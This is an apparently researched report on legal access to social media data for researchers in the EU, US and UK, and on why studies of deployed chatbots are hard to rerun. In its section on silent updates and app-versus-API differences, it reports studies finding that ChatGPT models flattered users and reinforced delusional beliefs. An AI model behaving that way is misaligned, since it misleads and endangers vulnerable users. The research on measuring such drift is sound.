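The Chinese online marketplace AliExpress avoided a decision on data access by making binding commitments, which the Commission counts among its actions to enforce researchers' rights. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), so the fine is not evidence that AliExpress broke its commitments on data access.

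### How often companies say yes

The DSA40 Data Access Tracker, run by a project based partly at Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, collects researchers' reports of what happened to their applications. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes results the project presented in March 2026. X had rejected about three quarters of the reported applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters.

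Researchers choose whether to report, so these figures may not match the companies' true approval rates. Those whose applications failed may be more likely to report, which would make every company look stricter than it is. That bias alone wouldn't explain the difference between X and TikTok, unless X's critics were especially likely to take part. The companies also report their approvals to the EU, so the tracker could be checked against those reports.

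The figures of 4.7 percent for 2024 and about 25 percent for 2026 don't establish that X's approval rate rose. The first comes from X's own records and the second from volunteers, and the tracker may include applications from both periods.

Approval rates also don't show how long researchers waited or whether the data were any good. TikTok looks generous in the tracker even though KInIT waited 21 months and some public videos are missing from TikTok's API. The tracker can't count projects that researchers narrowed to please a company, like the election proposal to X. The project's team found that application forms influence what researchers say they will study.

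### Taking X to court in Berlin

Researchers can sue platforms without waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies online political debate, has sued X twice with the help of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German legal organization.

The first case concerned Germany's February 2025 election. DRI and GFF filed it on February 4, and the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data less than 72 hours later (Euronews, 2025). The case returned to court in May (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2025), and DRI eventually lost because the court decided that the organization had waited too long to sue. German courts grant emergency orders only in urgent cases, and a delay of more than a month or two suggests that a case isn't urgent.

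For its next project, on Hungary's 2026 election, DRI gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on February 17, 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to provide quota-free API access until June 30. The data would cover about three months on either side of election day.

The appeal depended on where researchers can sue. Under EU rules, people normally have to sue a company in the country where it is based, which for X is Ireland. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who work for DRI and GFF, say that Ireland's high legal costs would deter most researchers. But the rules make an exception for torts, which are wrongs, such as negligence, that don't depend on a contract. The court treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort, so DRI could sue in Germany.

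The court also rejected X's argument that only individuals, not organizations, count as researchers. X had called DRI "an activist organization with political objectives", but the court didn't accept that as a reason to refuse access. DRI's law firm, Hausfeld, concludes in *Data access under the DSA* that researchers based in Germany can now enforce an individual right to data there.

That conclusion goes slightly too far, because German courts don't have to follow the ruling, though in practice they often follow higher courts. At EU level, Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that case law hasn't settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA themselves. Still, the judgment gives other researchers an example of a successful claim, including a time period that a court considered proportionate.

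Emergency orders suit research on upcoming elections much better than attempts to check old findings. A team that tried in 2028 to reproduce DRI's study would struggle to show that it couldn't wait for an ordinary lawsuit, and many of the posts might be gone by the time it won.

### Still waiting for non-public data

National regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the system opened. Most concerned social media, and their topics included illegal content, ad transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). X alone had received three times as many applications for public data in two months. The difference is to be expected, since applications for non-public data require much more preparation.

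*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access yet, but that a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting it. Four months later, on September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to Bruns. No approval appears to have become public since.

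The process is now slower than its timetable suggests. The 80 working days allowed for a first decision on an application filed on May 19 ended in the second week of September, just before Weller's talk. Regulators should therefore have decided on nearly all 49 applications by then, unless they had extended the deadlines. An application filed on the first day could have gone through every stage, including a dispute with the company and mediation, by about mid-July.

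Some of the delay comes from the applications themselves. Goanta and Iamnitchi's application, for example, didn't meet all the conditions. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval. But applicants had little to guide them, because regulators were still writing some of their guidance in May 2026, seven months after they began accepting applications.

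Because no request has been approved yet, the parts of the law that matter most for reproducibility are untested. Nobody knows whether a regulator would make a company preserve a dataset, how quickly companies would hand over data, or whether the data would match what users saw. The system may still work, but researchers planning a project for 2027 can't yet rely on it.

### Does the Act enable censorship?

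US Republicans argue that the DSA is a tool for censorship. The House Judiciary Committee presented the leaked X decision as "the EU's full secret censorship decision", and President Donald Trump also called the fine censorship. A few weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner.

The accusation doesn't fit the part of the decision about data access, which doesn't require X to remove any posts. The committee's report said researchers sought "coveted" internal data, but Marsh and Seiling reply that the case concerned public posts, which X already sold to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. The Commission also has to publish a version of its decisions, so the reasoning would not have stayed secret.

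The broader worry about the DSA is more reasonable. Companies must reduce risks to "civic discourse", a vague term, and can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover if they break the rules. A company might delete lawful posts to be safe. A researcher's report about harmful content could add to the pressure, because the Commission expects to use findings from research under Article 40 in enforcement.

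The DSA counts harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, as a systemic risk, so a researcher could use Article 40 to investigate whether X or Meta removes too many lawful posts. Moderation records would be the best evidence, but they are among the non-public data that nobody seems to have obtained. People who fear censorship therefore have their own reason to want Article 40 to work.

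Some evidence also weakens the complaint that the EU uses the DSA against American companies. Peers counts nearly half of the companies with designated services as non-American, and the AliExpress fine was more than four times as large as X's.

The dispute has already affected researchers personally. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the House committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, including people associated with DRI. In the Berlin case, X's lawyers argued that DRI's research was itself election interference. Researchers who depend on American funding or partners may decide not to apply, and they would not appear in the DSA40 tracker or the regulators' figures.

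## What protects researchers outside the European Union?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 40. Researchers there depend on what companies offer, what volunteers donate and what they can scrape. A company that objects to scraping usually sues under computer-misuse law or for breach of its terms of service. US courts have done much more to limit the misuse claims than the contract claims.

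### When does scraping count as hacking?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. Violators can face criminal charges, and companies can sue them over losses of at least $5,000. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorized access, prosecutors could charge a researcher for scraping public posts.

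The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he hadn't violated the law, because his improper purpose didn't change which records he was allowed to open. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either may enter part of a system or may not. The court didn't decide whether a contract can bar entry under this test or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

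A year later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to scraping. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. LinkedIn told it to stop. The court ruled that scraping pages anyone can open without a password probably doesn't violate the CFAA. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* quotes the court's warning that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may use public data they don't own could create "information monopolies".

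hiQ still lost the dispute. In November 2022, a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and a month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

A Ninth Circuit ruling of August 4, 2026, may help researchers who use browser extensions. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that can shop for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court lifted an order against Perplexity because the customer, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers. Volunteers in a browser-extension study also connect to the platform from their own browsers. But Perplexity's customers chose each task, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension reordered people's X feeds as the researchers had planned. The court didn't decide whether a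 developer with more control over its tool would be liable.

Companies can also stop this kind of research without suing anyone. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers used a browser extension to share the political ads they saw. Facebook said an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users' privacy. An FTC official replied that the order didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. The dispute never reached a court, so it left no ruling that other researchers could rely on.

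### Can terms of service forbid scraping?

X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is the main US test of enforcing a scraping ban against a research group. CCDH had scraped posts for reports on hate speech, although X's terms prohibited scraping without consent. X said the reports had driven advertisers away, costing it millions of dollars.

A federal judge dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, finding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X couldn't use a contract claim to recover money it had lost because of advertisers' reactions to the reports. The Knight Institute and other civil liberties groups had argued more broadly that enforcing a scraping ban against public-interest research would violate public policy. The judge didn't adopt that argument, which left the ban in place.

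X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* shows that the court had not ruled as of early December.

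Even a clear win for CCDH might not protect researchers in later cases. Later in 2024, X added its fixed $15,000 penalty for large-scale scraping. If a court enforced that clause, X wouldn't have to prove that scraping had cost it anything. X's terms also require disputes with American users to be heard in Texas, where federal courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

X's case against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, raised the different question of whether copyright law overrides a scraping ban. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that conflict with it. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint, reasoning that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" for posts that users own and only license to X.

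Alsup let X revive part of the case that November. According to McCarthy (2025), in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, X now blamed scrapers for having to buy 10 to 20 percent more server capacity. Alsup accepted this as a harm X could sue over. He also let X argue that Bright Data had deceived it by disguising bots as ordinary users, but he still barred the contract claims about copying public posts.

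Bright Data responded by accusing X of monopolizing public data. X asked the court to dismiss those claims, but in April 2025 the court let most of them proceed. Two months later, the companies said they had reached a settlement in principle, and the judge paused the case, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning about copyright.

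### The suits over AI training and search

Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for scraping posts to train its Claude models. The case involves 100,000 alleged visits by Anthropic's bots, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). Reddit based its claims on its user agreement and other state-law grounds, not on copyright. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims.

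Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back on March 30, 2026. She held that Reddit's restriction on commercial scraping creates obligations beyond those in copyright law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). Alsup had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about X's terms in the same federal district.

Anthropic made the preemption argument again in state court in August. The judge seemed receptive to Reddit's reply that the case also concerned users' privacy, but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026). No decision appears to be public yet.

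Reddit's suit against Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google results, relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This law bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Reddit (2025) alleged that in two weeks SerpApi and two other companies opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material. Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's tool to find Reddit posts for its AI answers.

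On July 31, 2026, a federal judge in New York let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. The defendants had argued that Google's bot-blocking system, SearchGuard, can't control access to results that any person can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door for residents but not for other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The judge hasn't decided whether Reddit's allegations are true.

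A California court had earlier dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google said too little about its licenses. That decision doesn't directly contradict the New York one, because Reddit described its agreement with Google in detail.

### Would these rulings apply to academics?

The Reddit and Bright Data rulings come from trial courts, so they don't bind anyone outside those cases. But other judges may adopt their reasoning, some of which would fit academic work better than the rest.

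Thompson's reasoning concerns commercial scraping, so a university team could distinguish itself from Anthropic. The team would have a harder time with X, whose terms ban scraping for any purpose. The server costs that revived X's case against Bright Data are less of a threat, since a team that downloads 10,000 posts puts almost no strain on X's servers.

The New York ruling is more worrying for researchers because the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls covers noncommercial users too. Sock-puppet audits, such as Ibrahim and colleagues' study of TikTok, depend on making software look like a person. A platform could argue that its bot detection works like SearchGuard and that such an audit bypasses it. Researchers who collect public pages without disguising their programs would be safer.

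The judge also took seriously the harm to Reddit's reputation when scrapers get around its deletion feature, which lets people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and trauma. Research archives that keep deleted posts could face the same objection.

McCarthy points out that a company can stop a scraper with one successful legal claim, so the scraper usually has to defeat them all. Winning can also take years. X sued CCDH in July 2023, and the case is still going even though CCDH won the first round. Few research groups could afford such a long case without free legal help.

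Researchers who settle a scraping claim can lose their data. In 2026, two software companies accused of scraping millions of LinkedIn profiles agreed to stay off the site permanently and destroy what they had collected, according to Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations*. If a university accepted similar terms, nobody could use the original files to reproduce the published studies based on them.

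### What Congress has proposed

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give American researchers a way to get data and some protection from lawsuits. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the current version on December 1, 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025).

The proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would let researchers at US universities and nonprofits use privacy-protected platform data for noncommercial work in the public interest. The National Science Foundation and the FTC would jointly approve projects. Researchers would have to show that each request was necessary and proportionate, and they couldn't get direct messages, biometric data or precise locations, according to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. Platforms would also have to publish information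 about their content, ads, algorithms and moderation. The Knight Institute supports the bill and says it would shield platform researchers from legal liability.

Like Article 40(4), the bill would have a public body decide who gets data. Its purpose is wider, since PolicyRisk's summary mentions no requirement to study systemic risk, so basic research might qualify more easily than in the EU.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's summary still lists it as "introduced". The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, as they have before.

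### The UK's unused power

The UK has gone further by passing a law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the Act doesn't itself give researchers any data. It lets the government create a system of access for research into online safety "if it chooses", according to *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. DSIT, the responsible ministry, preferred a broad power so that Ofcom's findings could inform the detailed rules.

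Ofcom's 2025 report found that researchers had fewer data tools and faced more legal risk when they scraped. It outlined three options: clarify the existing rules, impose new duties on platforms, or set up an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers.

The government doesn't appear to have used the power yet. In September, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) still described the new system as something to be built. Boutopoulou is the lead author of the final report of the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded program, set up this group of independent experts in 2025.

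After a year of gathering evidence from researchers, regulators, civil society groups and policymakers, the Taskforce published its final report on September 9, 2026. It concluded that researchers still face significant barriers in studying subjects such as children's wellbeing, misinformation and public health (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). That conclusion is unsurprising, because the Taskforce's terms of reference told it to "champion" better access (Smart Data Research UK, *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce*). But Ofcom, which had no such task, had already described much the same problem.

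The Taskforce recommends developing three routes together, because each supplies different data.

- For scraping, it wants regulators to publish clearer guidance soon. Later, Parliament could create a safe harbor, a legal protection for researchers who follow set rules.
- For data donation, it wants platforms and researchers to use standard procedures. Eventually, volunteers might authorize a continuing transfer through an API instead of requesting files and waiting for them. That could reduce the number who drop out.
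- For data that only platforms hold, it wants a statutory intermediary to approve researchers and manage secure access.

The intermediary is the most ambitious proposal and would take the longest to set up. The government would have to settle its funding, governance and technical design, which would also affect whether studies could be reproduced. If the intermediary kept a fixed copy of each dataset, a second team could apply to it and rerun the analysis. If it only passed requests to platforms, the data might be gone by the time the second team applied, as could happen under Article 40.

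British researchers already have one useful right. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them by computer for noncommercial research, and a contract can't take that right away. But the exception doesn't let them pass the copies to someone else without the copyright owner's permission, so it helps the original team much more than a team trying to reproduce its work. It also doesn't settle whether a researcher who breaks a site's terms still has lawful access.

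### One project in three places

Suppose a university team wants to know whether X's recommendation system spread false claims about voting before a national election. The team would need public posts, the feeds of a few hundred volunteers, and X's records of removed posts and A/B tests. Which of these it could collect depends on whether the team and the election are in the US, the UK or an EU country.

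| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts through X's API | At X's commercial price | At X's commercial price | A right to apply; X has promised free data |
| Public posts by scraping | Probably not hacking if no login is needed, but X could sue over its terms | Copyright law allows copying for analysis, but there is no safe harbor | The Commission says X may not ban qualified researchers from scraping |
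| Volunteers' own records | Volunteers may share them, but only some states guarantee a copy | Volunteers have a right to a copy | Volunteers have a right to a copy |
| Removed posts and A/B tests | Only if X agrees | Only if X agrees, until the government uses its power | Through a regulator, though nobody appears to have succeeded yet |
| Sharing API data with a second team | Within X's limits | Within X's limits | For data obtained under Article 40, only within the approved team |

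The EU team has the strongest rights to collect data but can share less of it. An American team that bought posts through the API could at least share the post IDs within X's limits.

An American or British team could also use Article 40 if its project helped explain a risk in the EU. But if X refused access, the team might have to enforce that right in a European court.

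## Why is a study of a deployed AI system hard to rerun?

Even with a legal right to data, a team trying to replicate a study of a chatbot also needs the same chatbot. By the time the team starts, the company may have retired the model, retrained it or changed the software around it. Even an unchanged chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

| Cause | What happens | What outsiders can detect |
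|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The company switches the model off | Requests fail, unless the company redirects them to a newer model |
| Silent update | The company changes the model but not its name | Statistical tests can reveal a change, but not what it was |
| New system prompt, filter or router | The company changes the software around the model | Behavior may change, but the cause is usually hidden |
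| Random sampling | Software picks each word partly by chance | Repeating a prompt shows how much answers vary |
| Server batching | Other people's requests affect rounding errors | Answers vary even with randomness switched off |
| App and API differ | The company runs different software around each | Sending both the same prompts shows the difference |

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

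A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

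Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at a temperature of 1. The more likely token's probability rises to 69 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98 percent at 0.1. At 0, the software always picks that token.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should produce the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on an open Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

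The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one ranks first. Researchers can't see or control how many other people are using the server.

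Engineers can prevent this by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for its own version.

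Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow the server for other users. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer cut a server's total output by 56 percent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size of the calculations the server runs, and produced 15 to 324 percent more output than servers that always used the slower method.

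Most studies don't need a system to repeat its answers word for word. A team that measures how often a chatbot refuses requests needs a stable rate, which it can estimate from many answers. Repeatable output would be more useful for detecting updates, because a single changed answer would then show that something in the system had changed. The change might only be in the hardware, though, since the fix doesn't guarantee the same answers on different chips or software versions.

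### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says it will not change. Their revised paper reports large differences for GPT-4:

| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly told prime from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
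| Wrote code that passed tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answered opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number task, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

The first version of the paper led to headlines about ChatGPT getting stupider. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that people had mistaken a change in behavior for a loss of ability. In the coding test, for example, the June version of the model had added formatting marks that stopped the code from running. Models gain most of their abilities in pretraining, the expensive first stage of training. Companies then regularly adjust how a model responds through fine-tuning, which is cheaper.

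The 500 numbers in the original math test were all prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites.

The revised paper's 84 percent comes from 500 primes and 500 composites, but this may not answer the objection, because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version may therefore have classified the easy composites correctly and done no better than chance on the hard ones.

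The June version called about 99 percent of the numbers composite, so its score of 51 percent reflects giving the same answer nearly every time. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four. The objection is correct about the code, and it casts serious doubt on whether the math result shows a loss of ability.

But a change in behavior is enough to make a study hard to replicate. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, someone who reused a March prompt in June would have got different results even if GPT-4 had lost no ability. The differences were also too large to come from random sampling alone. When Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, 2.8 percent of opinion answers changed between runs of the March version and 7.0 percent between runs of the June version, compared with 27 percent between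 the two versions.

### How often do models change without notice?

In the 2023 comparison, the dates in the snapshots' names showed that they were different models. Changes are harder to find when the name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), safety policies and servers without changing the address customers send requests to. Some may also switch to a compressed copy of the model to save money.

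Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes. Once an hour, their program sent the letter "x" to each of 189 API endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer models. It requested one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. Batching makes these numbers fluctuate, so the team compared averages over 24 requests before and after each point in time. In tests on models the team ran itself, the method could detect a single small step of fine-tuning. Monitoring an endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year.

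Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a company hosting the model will keep its service the same. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked about suspected changes.

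The team detected no changes at OpenAI, which is reassuring but not conclusive. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a filter that blocks only dangerous requests wouldn't affect the reply to "x". The method also can't distinguish a retrained model from new server software. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, supplied log probabilities.

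Even a dated snapshot of a model may not stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the GPT-4o snapshot of August 6, 2024, as a judge in an experiment on AI agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, a measure of how strongly the judge influenced the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs.

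The study calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. It checked that the procedure and the model name were the same, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a software fault, such as a program that failed to read the judge's replies. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025, though that doesn't rule out one in 2026.

Some model names do not guarantee a fixed version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They compared their October 2025 results for the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" with results from the SpiralBench benchmark that August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting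 help. By October, the ratio had reversed.

The team didn't run the August test itself, but both tests used the same 14 opening prompts, and the results for GPT-4o hardly changed between them. A difference in method would probably have affected GPT-4o too, so an update to the GPT-5 endpoint is a good explanation, although only OpenAI can confirm it.

More recent drift may be smaller. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate political actions repeatedly before the US midterm elections. For Google's Gemini and three Claude configurations, ratings of the same action 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 between different chatbots on the same day. Some of the change over time is presumably random variation, and the approaching election may have added to the change, according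 to the study.

### Why API results may not apply to the app

Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people use an app. The company may put different software around the model in each. This can include a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's message, a filter, which checks messages or replies and can block them, and a router, which selects which of several models will answer.

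Changing a system prompt can alter a chatbot for all its users without retraining. According to Chauvin and colleagues, this happened three times in 2025 with Grok on X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

Kirgis and colleagues compared the app with the API by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5. Another AI model played the user. For the app, research assistants copied every message by hand, using new accounts and temporary chats so that earlier conversations couldn't affect later ones. Two assistants then graded the replies.

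GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved somewhat worse in the app. OpenAI had described the tested endpoints as matching the models in ChatGPT.

The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per version, and the graders agreed only moderately. The team also reached the API through OpenRouter, which might have introduced other differences. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an API test describes what ChatGPT's users experience. Kirgis and colleagues add that ChatGPT's router can send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and researchers cannot test this automatically on a large scale.

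### What happens when a model disappears

In March 2023, OpenAI gave researchers less than a week's notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that wrote computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that OpenAI announced the closure on a Monday and planned it for that Thursday, March 23. The essay found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and the number that used it is probably higher. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for access for a limited time.

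Other teams could still check published analyses of Codex if the original researchers had saved its outputs. Without access to the model, they couldn't try new prompts or find out whether a result depended on a prompt's exact wording. There appears to be no similar count of papers affected by more recent retirements.

The main providers now publish retirement policies:

| Provider | Notice | After retirement |
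|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialized versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Requests fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights |
| Google Cloud | Announces a date after releasing the next stable version, and blocks new access a month before retirement | The model is no longer accessible |

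These notice periods don't always apply. OpenAI makes an exception for safety and legal compliance. It also announced on October 14, 2026, that the GPT-4o snapshots would leave the API on January 14, 2027. This three months' notice is half its stated minimum for generally available models, and its schedule includes no explanation. Researchers can test the suspected silent update of GPT-4o only until the snapshots are removed. Anthropic warns that some partner companies set their own retirement dates for Claude models.

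When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after some subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the app again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

By the time the ChatGPT study by Kirgis and colleagues came out in April 2026, nobody could fully repeat it. OpenAI had removed both tested models from the ordinary app. It had also scheduled a mid-February shutdown of the GPT-4o endpoint used in the study, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. The GPT-5 snapshot that served as an additional grader will shut down on December 11.

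When a provider redirects requests from an old model to a new one, a researcher's program may keep running and collect answers from the new model, which can cause more confusion than an outright shutdown. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o services from March 9, 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on December 1, Google announced automatic routing for some Gemini models it plans to retire.

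Governments can interrupt access too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A team in the middle of a study would have lost almost three weeks and had to check whether the restored models still behaved the same way.

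### What a rise in refusals can tell researchers

Suppose a team sends a chatbot 500 prompts about medicines in March and sends them again in September. The chatbot refuses 60 of them (12 percent) the first time and 90 (18 percent) the second. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two rates would typically vary by chance:

SE = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) ≈ 0.0225

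The gap of 0.06 is about 2.7 standard errors. If the true refusal rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because the team used the same prompts twice, it can get a more precise result by comparing the two answers to each prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work that recommends this method. If the chatbot refused 35 prompts it had previously answered and answered five it had previously refused, the gap would be almost five standard errors.

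The formula can also make a result look too certain. If the 500 prompts were 50 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot treated all ten wordings alike, the team would have only 50 independent observations and the gap would be 0.8 standard errors. Kaplan cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Even at the lower end of that range, a reported gap of 2.7 standard errors would actually be about 1.6, which could easily be chance.

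Even a statistically convincing rise in refusals wouldn't show which component had changed. The company might have retrained the model, added a warning about medicines to the system prompt, tightened a filter or routed more questions to a cautious model. If the team used an AI model to classify replies as refusals, that model might have changed instead, as Google's Perspective API did while researchers were using it to score toxicity.

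To narrow down the cause, the team could have the current judge rescore the March replies. If it now counted 90 of them as refusals, the chatbot might not have changed. The team could also repeat any test it ran in March on a dated snapshot through the API. If refusals rose only in the app, that would suggest a change in the app's software or a newer model behind it, but the team would need the company's records to know which.

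### Which remedies work?

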